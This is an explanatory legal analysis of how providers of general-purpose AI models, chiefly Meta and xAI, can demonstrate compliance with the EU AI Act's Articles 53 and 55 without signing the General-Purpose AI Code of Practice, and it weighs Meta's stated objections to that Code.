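# Demonstrating compliance with the EU AI Act without signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

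## What the AI Act asks of model providers and what the Code is for

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with the general-purpose models on which many of those products run, and with the companies that supply the models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, sets out in detail one way for those companies to comply with Chapter V.

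Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind every provider, so a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Two large American developers are in that position. Meta has signed none of the Code, and xAI has signed one of its three chapters. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for model providers, supervises both companies. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are legally the same authority.

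### Which models and which companies

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. This definition contains no number, which makes it hard to apply to a borderline model. The European Commission supplied one in its July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (the Guidelines). These are not legally binding, but the Commission says they set out the interpretation that will guide enforcement.

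The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, summarises the test in its *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total over a training run is the usual measure of how much computation went into a model. A model with about a billion parameters and a substantial training set would typically exceed the threshold. Narrow models, such as those that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather, do not count as general-purpose even if they exceed it.

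The provider is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge", according to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, so a company can be a provider even if it gives its model away. Meta, for example, let outsiders download the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for free. A repository does not become the provider of a model that another company uploads to it. The rules also cover models that a company builds into its own AI systems, or uses in internal processes essential to a service for others, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

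A company outside the EU can be a provider too. Under the Guidelines, if somebody builds its model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the model has reached the EU market. The original developer is then the provider unless it had explicitly excluded use in the EU, in which case the provider is the company that built the system. Firms that fine-tune an existing model usually don't become providers, because the modification would have to take more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

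The heaviest duties fall on models with systemic risk. The Act means by this a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition gives two ways for a model to enter the category:

- It has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.
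- The Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts.

In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, and that only a handful of companies were developing such models. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology advances, but it was still 10^25 in the text in force on 27 July 2026. Besides the final training run, the count includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards, but it excludes failed experiments and evaluation runs. Under the Guidelines, a company may use an estimate that is within 30 per cent if it documents its assumptions.

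A provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition allows two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will, so the notice can fall due during training. In the same notice, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, for instance by citing benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission designates the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, on new evidence. These rules apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code, so Meta must notify the Commission just as OpenAI must.

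### The duties

The main obligations for model providers are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The table summarizes *Article 53* from the European Commission's edition and *Article 55* from the Future of Life Institute's.

| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
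| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities on request |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template |
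| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity |

Open-source models are partly exempt. If a provider releases a model under a genuinely free licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, the first two duties in the table do not apply. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. Models with systemic risk are not exempt from any of the duties, so a frontier developer gets no exemption under these articles by releasing its weights.

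Much in these provisions depends on words of degree. Article 55, for example, requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining how much is adequate. It also does not list the systemic risks that a provider has to assess. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it mentioned risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These categories narrow the subject but do not specify which tests to run or how good the results have to be.

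### The Code

The Code is meant to fill that gap. Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice that turn the duties into specific measures, and the AI Office began coordinating the drafting of this one in November 2024. Independent experts wrote the text. According to the OECD, more than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including AI developers. According to the Kris Yotam wiki entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the earlier drafts date from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version was more than two months late.

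The Code has three separately authored chapters, which follow the Act's division of obligations. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53 and concern all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55 and concerns only the few providers with systemic-risk models.

The Transparency chapter consists mostly of a standard Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory fills in the form for each model, covering matters such as its architecture, training data and energy use. The signatory keeps the form current, stores it for ten years, and responds within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model.

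The Copyright chapter is largely about web crawlers, the programs that collect training text from the internet. A signatory's crawlers may not get around paywalls and must respect robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. The signatory also takes technical steps against infringing output and gives rights holders an address for complaints. Doing all this does not guarantee that a company complies with copyright law, because the courts ultimately decide that.

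The Safety and Security chapter is the most demanding. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. The Framework must contain criteria, with safety margins, for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and the signatory commits to go ahead with a model only when its risks meet those criteria. Before releasing a model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report with the risk assessment and mitigations for that model.

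Incident reporting is the clearest example of how the Code relates to the Act. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines that depend on the severity of the incident, such as two days for one that affects critical infrastructure. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but it has to decide what that means and be ready to defend its interpretation.

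A code of this kind is useful only if the regulator accepts that it covers the law. Article 56, as it read in 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's edition, required the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, to assess whether the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. (An amendment of July 2026 has since changed the wording of *Article 56*.) The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the Board confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. That confirmation applies to the text and does not certify any signatory, and the Commission still monitors whether signatories do what they promised. It also does not make the Code compulsory or the only adequate method.

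### The timetable

The AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, for models that reach the market after that day. For the first year the Commission had no powers to enforce them, and it expected providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include the power to demand information, order a recall and impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under *Article 111* in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act.

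The 2026 delay to the AI Act did not move the dates for general-purpose models. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

Meta's deadlines differ by model. If it placed a Llama model on the EU market in early 2025, that model would fall under the 2027 date. As of December 2026, Meta would have about eight months left to prepare its documentation, copyright policy and training summary, and to meet the Article 55 duties if the model carries systemic risk. The Guidelines would not require Meta to retrain a model of that age, or make it "unlearn" data, where that is technically or economically infeasible, as long as Meta justifies this in the documentation.

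A model from Muse, Meta's newer family, gets no such period if it enters the EU market in 2026, so the duties apply from the day of release. If Meta had released it in the spring, it would have had to comply fully for some months before the Commission could penalise a failure. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the same duties with its full powers. The later deadline applies to individual models, so Meta cannot carry it over from Llama to Muse. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons extended the transitional rule to modified versions where both the original and the modified model reached the market before 2 August 2025.

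### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code. The best-known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission lists xAI separately as a signatory to the Safety and Security chapter only, so xAI is a non-signatory for transparency and copyright.

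The date matters because the list of signatories has become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 on 17 April 2026 and the present 21 by 1 August 2026. It had removed eight (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and added one, AI Studio Delta. The Commission did not explain the removals on the page. None of the eight is a major model developer, so the shorter list is poor evidence that frontier companies are abandoning the Code.

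Meta is on none of these lists because it announced before the first one appeared that it would not sign. In 2026 it did join a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, and the European Commission counts it among that code's prominent signatories. That code covers the Act's labelling rules and does not help Meta demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also missing from the September list, and any of them that places a general-purpose model on the EU market needs its own way to demonstrate compliance.

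## What the law accepts in place of the Code

Two nearly identical paragraphs of the AI Act govern how a provider that has not signed the Code can show that it complies. Article 53(4) covers the duties in Article 53(1) on documentation, copyright and the training summary. Article 55(2) covers the systemic-risk duties in Article 55(1). The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed neither paragraph. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the current text of both.

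A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission) is available. Complying with such a standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. A provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" or does not comply with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

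The "or" in the last sentence is careless drafting, because the sentence only makes sense if it applies to providers that follow neither a code nor a standard. Read literally, it also applies to providers that follow just one of them. No standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so every signatory would still have to demonstrate alternative means, and signing would achieve nothing.

| Route | What the provider has to show | What the provider gains | Open in December 2026? |
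|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | That it carries out the commitments it signed | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | That it complies with the standard | A presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers | No |
| Alternative adequate means | What it has done, and why that fulfils the duties | The Commission's assessment of its own case | Yes |

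The routes differ mainly in who has to prove the point. If a provider complies with a harmonised standard, the authority has to show that the provider is still in breach, whereas a provider that relies on alternative means has to show that it complies. In its Guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. Neither paragraph sets a form or deadline for the Commission's assessment or requires a formal decision, so a provider cannot count on receiving a certificate.

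It is less clear who bears the burden of proof when the Commission wants to impose a fine. In EU competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement. A provider could argue that the same rule applies under the AI Act, despite the words "shall demonstrate".

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), the three routes, including "alternative adequate means", cover only the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). A company from outside the EU must still appoint an authorised representative in the EU under Article 54, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption, which does not extend to models with systemic risk. Article 52 also requires providers to notify the Commission of such models.

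A provider can use different routes for different duties. xAI, for example, relies on the Code for Article 55 and on alternative means for Article 53. The Act expressly provides only for the reverse case, in which a provider without systemic-risk models limits itself to the Article 53 part of a code. The European Commission's view is that a provider loses the benefits of the Code only for the chapters it leaves out, although one could argue from the Act's wording that a partial signature brings no benefits at all.

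A company might also follow every measure in the Code without signing it. The Act does not define "adhere", but under Article 56(7) the AI Office may invite providers to adhere, which suggests a formal act of joining. The European Commission's FAQ treats signing and adhering as much the same thing. It is safer to assume that such a company is still relying on alternative means, though it would find compliance unusually easy to demonstrate.

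### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Many summaries of the Code overstate its legal effect. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says regulators will generally treat adherence as proof of compliance. A memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, raises the possibility of a "safe harbour" and reports that the AI Office will treat signatories that follow the Code as meeting the relevant obligations.

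That is not the legal position, though it may describe how the AI Office intends to behave. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. The European Commission draws the same contrast between standards and codes in the Guidelines. In recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation, the European Union confirmed that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and are not binding in their own right, but this one agrees with the operative text.

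A signatory could do everything in the Safety and Security chapter, and the AI Office could still think its protection against cyber misuse is too weak to satisfy Article 55(1)(b). The AI Office would weigh adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, probably strong evidence, along with everything else. If the provider had complied with a harmonised standard covering that duty, the AI Office would first have to rebut a presumption of compliance. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* warns that adherence to the separate code on marking AI output, which the Commission and the AI Board found adequate in July 2026, is not conclusive proof of compliance either.

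In practice, a signatory may not notice the difference. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. But this is a policy in non-binding guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw.

Meta therefore gave up less by refusing to sign than is commonly thought. It lost a simpler way to show that it complies and some goodwill at the AI Office. Signing would not have given it a presumption of conformity.

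### Whether the Code is "approved"

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to an "approved" code, and for a year it was arguable whether the Code was one. The older text of Article 56(6), which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, contained two separate procedures. The AI Office and the Board assessed a code's adequacy, and the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity" within the EU by implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes.

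The Code went through the assessment but not the Act's approval procedure. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code "adequately covers the obligations" in the two articles, as quoted by Dastra, a compliance software company. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, recorded that the Board would issue its own assessment and that the Code remained subject to monitoring and possible adaptation. Some lawyers nevertheless called this approval, which is fair in everyday English. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025), for example, describes the Code as "formally approved on 1 August 2025".

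The Guidelines, published eight days after the Code, require only that the AI Office and the Board assess a code as adequate for it to count as "approved". At one point the Commission's questions and answers on the Code seemed to suggest that approval required an implementing act, since they linked the Code's legal effect to one. If it did, no signatory would be adhering to an approved code, and OpenAI and Google would have to demonstrate alternative adequate means, as Meta does.

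The EU's data protection law supports the Guidelines' reading. Under that law, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission decides separately whether to give it general validity. If Article 56 follows the same pattern, the finding of adequacy was the approval, and an implementing act would be a further step.

The 2026 amendment makes the question much easier. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. The European Union deleted the power to approve a code by implementing act and, with it, the power to give a code general validity. Its reasoning, in recital 41, was that a code with such limited legal effect did not need approval of that kind, and that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (The recital cites Article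 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, where it evidently means Article 55(2).)

The legislature left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but a finding of adequacy is now the only procedure it can refer to. The Code almost certainly counts as approved, although only the EU courts could settle this. A non-signatory would gain little by arguing that the Code is not approved, because even if it won, it would still have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, and signatories would have to do so too.

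The Commission can no longer give the Code "general validity", and that change matters more to Meta. The Act never explained the term. It might have meant only that the whole EU would recognise the Code. On a stronger reading, the Code would have become the only set of rules providers could use to demonstrate compliance, with no alternative route.

Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, or if no code was finished by 2 August 2025. The Commission interprets this power as covering all providers. The drafters finished the Code about three weeks before the deadline. Meta refused to sign it but benefits from the finding that it is adequate, because while that finding stands, the Commission has no ground under Article 56(9) for imposing common rules on all providers.

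### How far the standards have come

A harmonised standard would give a provider outside the Code a presumption of conformity, which is better than what signatories have now. The Commission first sends a request to the European standardisation organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, whose working groups draft the standard by consensus. The Commission then assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, the presumption depends on that publication.

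Work on standards for general-purpose models seems hardly to have started. Months after the Code came out, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for these models. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) therefore gives too hopeful a picture when it describes the Code as a tool for use while external bodies develop the technical standards. The standards already in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, and the European Union gave their lateness as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

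The amending regulation does little to speed up standards for general-purpose models. It adds a subparagraph to Article 40(2) requiring the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, but this requirement concerns the high-risk requirements in Chapter III. Osborne Clarke considers it unclear whether the new text replaces the rest of Article 40(2), which includes the Commission's existing duty to request standards for general-purpose models. Under the regulation's wording, the new subparagraph "is added", so the existing duty should survive.

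Standardisation can take years, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by the European think tank interface. Drafting the Code took eleven months. If the Commission requested a standard in early 2027 and the work took two years, for example, the standard would arrive in 2029. It could come sooner, but the record on standards for high-risk systems is not encouraging. A standard is very unlikely to be ready by August 2027, when the duties begin to apply to older models, so a provider with a model already on the market should not plan on having one.

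As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. Under Article 41, the Commission can do this only after it has requested a standard and that request has failed, for instance because the standards bodies refused it or missed the deadline.

In the meantime, a provider can still use technical standards that are not harmonised. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards when assessing compliance. For example, implementing an international information security standard could support a provider's claim that its cybersecurity is adequate, although it would not shift the burden of proof.

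Signatories may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. After that, they too would have to comply with the standard or demonstrate alternative means of compliance.

### What "adequate" means

For now, a provider outside the Code depends on how the word "adequate" is interpreted, and Article 3 of the Act does not define it. The closest thing to a definition is in recital 12 of the amending regulation, which covers safeguards against sexual deepfakes. To be adequate, those safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital does not govern Articles 53 and 55, but it suggests that the legislature thinks of adequacy in terms of results.

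One reading is that alternative means must achieve as much as the Code. Heise online's news report *AI regulation* paraphrases the choice this way, as following the code or meeting "comparable standards". The reading is plausible because the Code is the only set of measures for these duties that the Commission has found adequate, and the gap analysis uses it as the point of comparison. Signatories could also fairly complain if a competitor were allowed to achieve less.

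The other reading is that alternative means are adequate if they fulfil the duties as the Act words them, whatever the Code contains. On this reading, if the Code goes further than the Act, a provider could do less than the Code sets out and still comply with the law. A legal commentator on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, argued in April 2025 that the third draft did exceed the Act's obligations. But that criticism was of a draft, so a provider would have to make the argument again for each measure in the final text.

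The wording of the Act favours the second reading. Under Article 56(6), the Commission judges a code by whether it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It would be odd to judge alternative means by a different test that treats the Code as the minimum. Article 41(5) gives stronger support, because it requires a provider that departs from common specifications to justify that its own solutions meet the obligations "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The legislature could have required equivalence in Articles 53(4) and 55(2) too, but did not. The Guidelines also fit this reading, because they ask providers to explain how their measures ensure compliance with the Act and offer the gap analysis only as an example.

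In practice the two readings may often have the same result. Article 55 requires model evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the practice of the large developers that signed the Code will help define that standard. Skadden expects the Code to shape what regulators look for. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch policy group ALLAI, lists gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation as ways for non-signatories to show that they comply. A provider that does less than the Code requires on some point will probably have to explain why.

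The readings can differ on incident reporting, for example if a provider takes five days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, where the Code allows two.

- If alternative means must match the Code measure by measure, the provider has fallen short.
- If they must match it only in overall result, the provider might make up for the delay, for instance with an informal warning to the AI Office on the first day.
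- If the Act is the yardstick, the question is whether five days was "undue delay" in the circumstances. A provider that spent the time confirming that its model was involved, and kept records of that work, would have a reasonable argument. One that left the report waiting for a signature would not.

The Code's 14-day limit for answering questions from companies that build on a model is probably easier to depart from. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to supply the information but sets no such deadline. A provider that publishes thorough documentation at release and takes a month to answer follow-up questions could plausibly satisfy the Act, though it would miss the Code's deadline.

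Other measures in the Code leave no such room, because the Act contains the same or very similar requirements. For example, signatories keep their model documentation for ten years, and Article 54(3) requires the authorised representative of a non-EU provider to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. That period applies to a systemic-risk model from Meta however "adequate" is interpreted.

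## Deciding whether to sign: Meta's refusal and its objections

Articles 53 and 55 bind a provider whether or not it signs the Code, so signing mostly affects how it proves compliance. A provider can sign all three chapters, as Google and OpenAI did, only some of them, as xAI did, or none, as Meta did. It can also keep the model off the EU market, in which case it doesn't have to prove compliance.

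The Guidelines require a developer that wants to keep a model off the EU market to exclude the EU explicitly, so simply not launching there is not enough. Meta tried something close to this in September 2024. Its licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the versions that can read images from people and companies based in the EU, but it let European consumers use products that contained them. An American app maker could therefore still have offered the model to users in Paris. This had no consequences under the Act because the duties did not yet apply, but a provider that relied on such a licence today would probably fail to keep its model off the EU market.

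Meta has released its newer models in the EU, but late. Its Muse agent, an assistant that handles email and books appointments, reached the United States on 8 September 2026, Canada later that month and the United Kingdom in November. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that it was appearing in app stores in Germany and Romania by 7 December. Meta has not explained the order, so the three-month gap is not evidence that the AI Act caused a delay. The agent runs on Muse Spark, one of Meta's own general-purpose models, so by offering it in the EU, Meta has brought that model under Chapter V of the Act without signing the Code.

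### What the Commission offers signatories

The European Commission says that signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty and trust than proving compliance by other methods. The most useful benefit in daily work is probably having an agreed standard. The AI Office focuses on whether a signatory keeps its commitments, so both sides know beforehand what it will examine.

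Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how the Code applies in practice and keep its application consistent. Meta has no seat because it has not signed any part of the Code, but the taskforce's interpretations will probably shape what the AI Office expects of every provider.

The Commission also promised some patience at the start. If a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat it as having broken them, and would assume good faith. The Commission explained that the Code had only just appeared and that some measures, such as those for cybersecurity, take time. A provider that signs in December 2026, seventeen months after publication, should not count on the same treatment.

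Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of global turnover (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, which would put its maximum fine close to $5 billion. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. Article 101 of the Act gives some basis for expecting smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when setting the amount, but it does not guarantee a reduction or specify its size.

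A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its withdrawal would be public and would draw attention to whatever it had stopped doing. The AI Office would also keep the documents it had already received.

Signing the Code does not prevent the Commission from asking a provider for more information. In autumn 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

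### What Meta said

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. In the text reproduced in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained of "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that this over-reach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that build on it.

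When Kaplan turned the Code down on 18 July, the Commission had published its Guidelines that same day, and the member states and the AI Office had yet to approve the Code, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. The Commission confirmed two weeks later that signatories could rely on the Code, so some of the uncertainty he complained about may have gone by 1 August.

But Kaplan had already rejected the Code in draft. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, he called it "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible*. Kroet reported him as saying that the draft added rules beyond the AI Act and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. He was criticising the second draft, and the experts wrote two more versions before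 July. Either they left in what bothered Meta, or Meta's objection was never mainly about particular clauses. Kaplan's post names no clauses, so it does not show which explanation is right.

He was not the only critic in February. Eight digital-industry lobby groups had told the Commission in January that the draft added requirements the Act did not contain. Nover reports in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Google's Kent Walker called the draft a step in the wrong direction, though Google signed the code six months later.

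In July Kaplan also cited a letter in which large European companies asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". His post, as reproduced in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, mentions 44 companies and names Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, while the version in ITPro says "over 40" and names none. ITPro itself lists Google and Meta among the companies behind the letter, which seems inconsistent with Kaplan's description of it as a letter from European businesses.

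The letter is weak support for Kaplan's case because it asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, and a company can want more time to comply with a law without thinking that the Code exceeds it. Mistral, for example, asked for the delay but still signed the Code after the Commission refused the request, a refusal reported in The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The companies later got part of what they wanted when the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

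### Testing "legal uncertainties"

Since Kaplan gave no examples, any list of what he meant is inference. Three features of the Code are likely candidates.

One objection to the Code is that its legal effect is limited. Signing creates no presumption of conformity, so a signatory cannot be certain that it has done enough. Refusing to sign doesn't remove that uncertainty, because Meta has no presumption either and also lacks a text that the Commission has already found adequate.

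The Code's wording is more open to criticism. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret one of the Safety and Security chapter's ten commitments. Commitment 8 requires a provider to divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff and management, give those people enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report examines the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, as a lawyer would with a statute, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. The need for this guidance fifteen months after the Code was published suggests that the terms are unclear.

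The Act is even vaguer than the Code, so for most duties the Code narrows the range of possible readings. But signatories also commit to some terms that non-signatories never have to interpret. For example, signatories promise a healthy risk culture, which Article 55 doesn't mention. Because the AI Office has said it will supervise signatories' commitments, a disagreement over what that phrase means becomes a compliance problem. This drawback of signing is probably too small to justify refusing the whole Code.

 

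The third possible objection, that the Code may change after a company signs it, is mostly misplaced. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, so a company that signed in 2025 could face a different text by 2027. But the European Commission has said that it will invite signatories to sign any updated version, which means that new commitments need a new signature. The AI Office can still issue guidance on what the existing terms mean without anybody's consent.

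### Testing "beyond the scope of the AI Act"

This objection is easier to check because readers can compare the two texts directly. The four measures below are the ones a company in Meta's position would most plausibly have had in mind, though this selection is again an inference.

| Measure in the Code | Nearest words in the Act | Does the measure go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model for systemic risks, with some exceptions | Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Yes, on the wording |
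| Publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | None in Article 55; Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of training content only | Yes |
| Build in technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright | Article 53(1)(c): have a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Arguably |
| Use safeguards that withstand attack, including attempts to remove them by further training | Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's use | Mostly no |

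The legislature let providers choose between internal and outside evaluation. Recital 114 of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", and Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, has "internal and/or external". The Code makes outside evaluation the default. A signatory can skip it if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Kaplan's objection has merit here, but it may weaken over time. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, and if most frontier developers bring in outside testers, a company that relies only on its own staff will find it harder to show that it meets that standard.

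Meta can hardly object to outside assessment itself. In September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a White House pledge that includes third-party evaluation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. A company could consistently accept outside evaluation under such a pledge and refuse it where a regulator can impose fines, but it would then be objecting more to enforcement than to evaluation.

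Publication is the clearest example in Kaplan's favour, because nothing in Article 55 obliges a provider to tell the public how it manages systemic risk. The Code requires publication only where necessary and lets companies remove commercially sensitive details, but this still adds to what Article 55 requires. In practice it would have been a small burden for Meta, which had published its own Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

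The Code's copyright measure on model output arguably goes beyond the Act, but the case is not clear. Article 53(1)(c) specifically mentions rights holders' opt-outs, which concern training data, and does not mention what a model produces. But it also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, and a model that reproduces a protected song can infringe that law, so a policy with no safeguards on output would seem incomplete.

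A commitment to robust safeguards is much harder to keep for a company that releases an open model than for one that serves its model from its own computers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot see how people use their copies, and it cannot repair or recall them. Anybody with the skill can train the safeguards away. The Code makes some allowance for this. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the provider publishes them, and safeguards may take account of how the provider releases the model.

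Most of the difficulty, however, comes from the Act. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use, and the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Refusing the Code changes neither. The objection also fits Meta less well than it did in early 2025. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has opened a small model with 30 billion parameters and kept its flagship closed. In October, Meta had not said what it would do with the weights of Muse Wonder. The article adds that this choice determines Meta's obligations under the Act, but an earlier article, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), had explained that it does not do so for a model with systemic risk.

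Supporters of the Code have three replies of unequal strength to the charge of over-reach. The first is that the Code's whole purpose was to add detail, and that it would have been useless if it had only repeated the Act. When the experts were writing it, Article 56 called for codes to cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk. This reply answers complaints about length or precision, but it is a weaker defence of the publication measure, which adds a separate demand rather than making an existing one more exact.

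Supporters can also point out that the drafters removed a provision in the third draft that would have had signatories look into the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Complaints from early 2025, including Kaplan's, may therefore concern demands that were later dropped.

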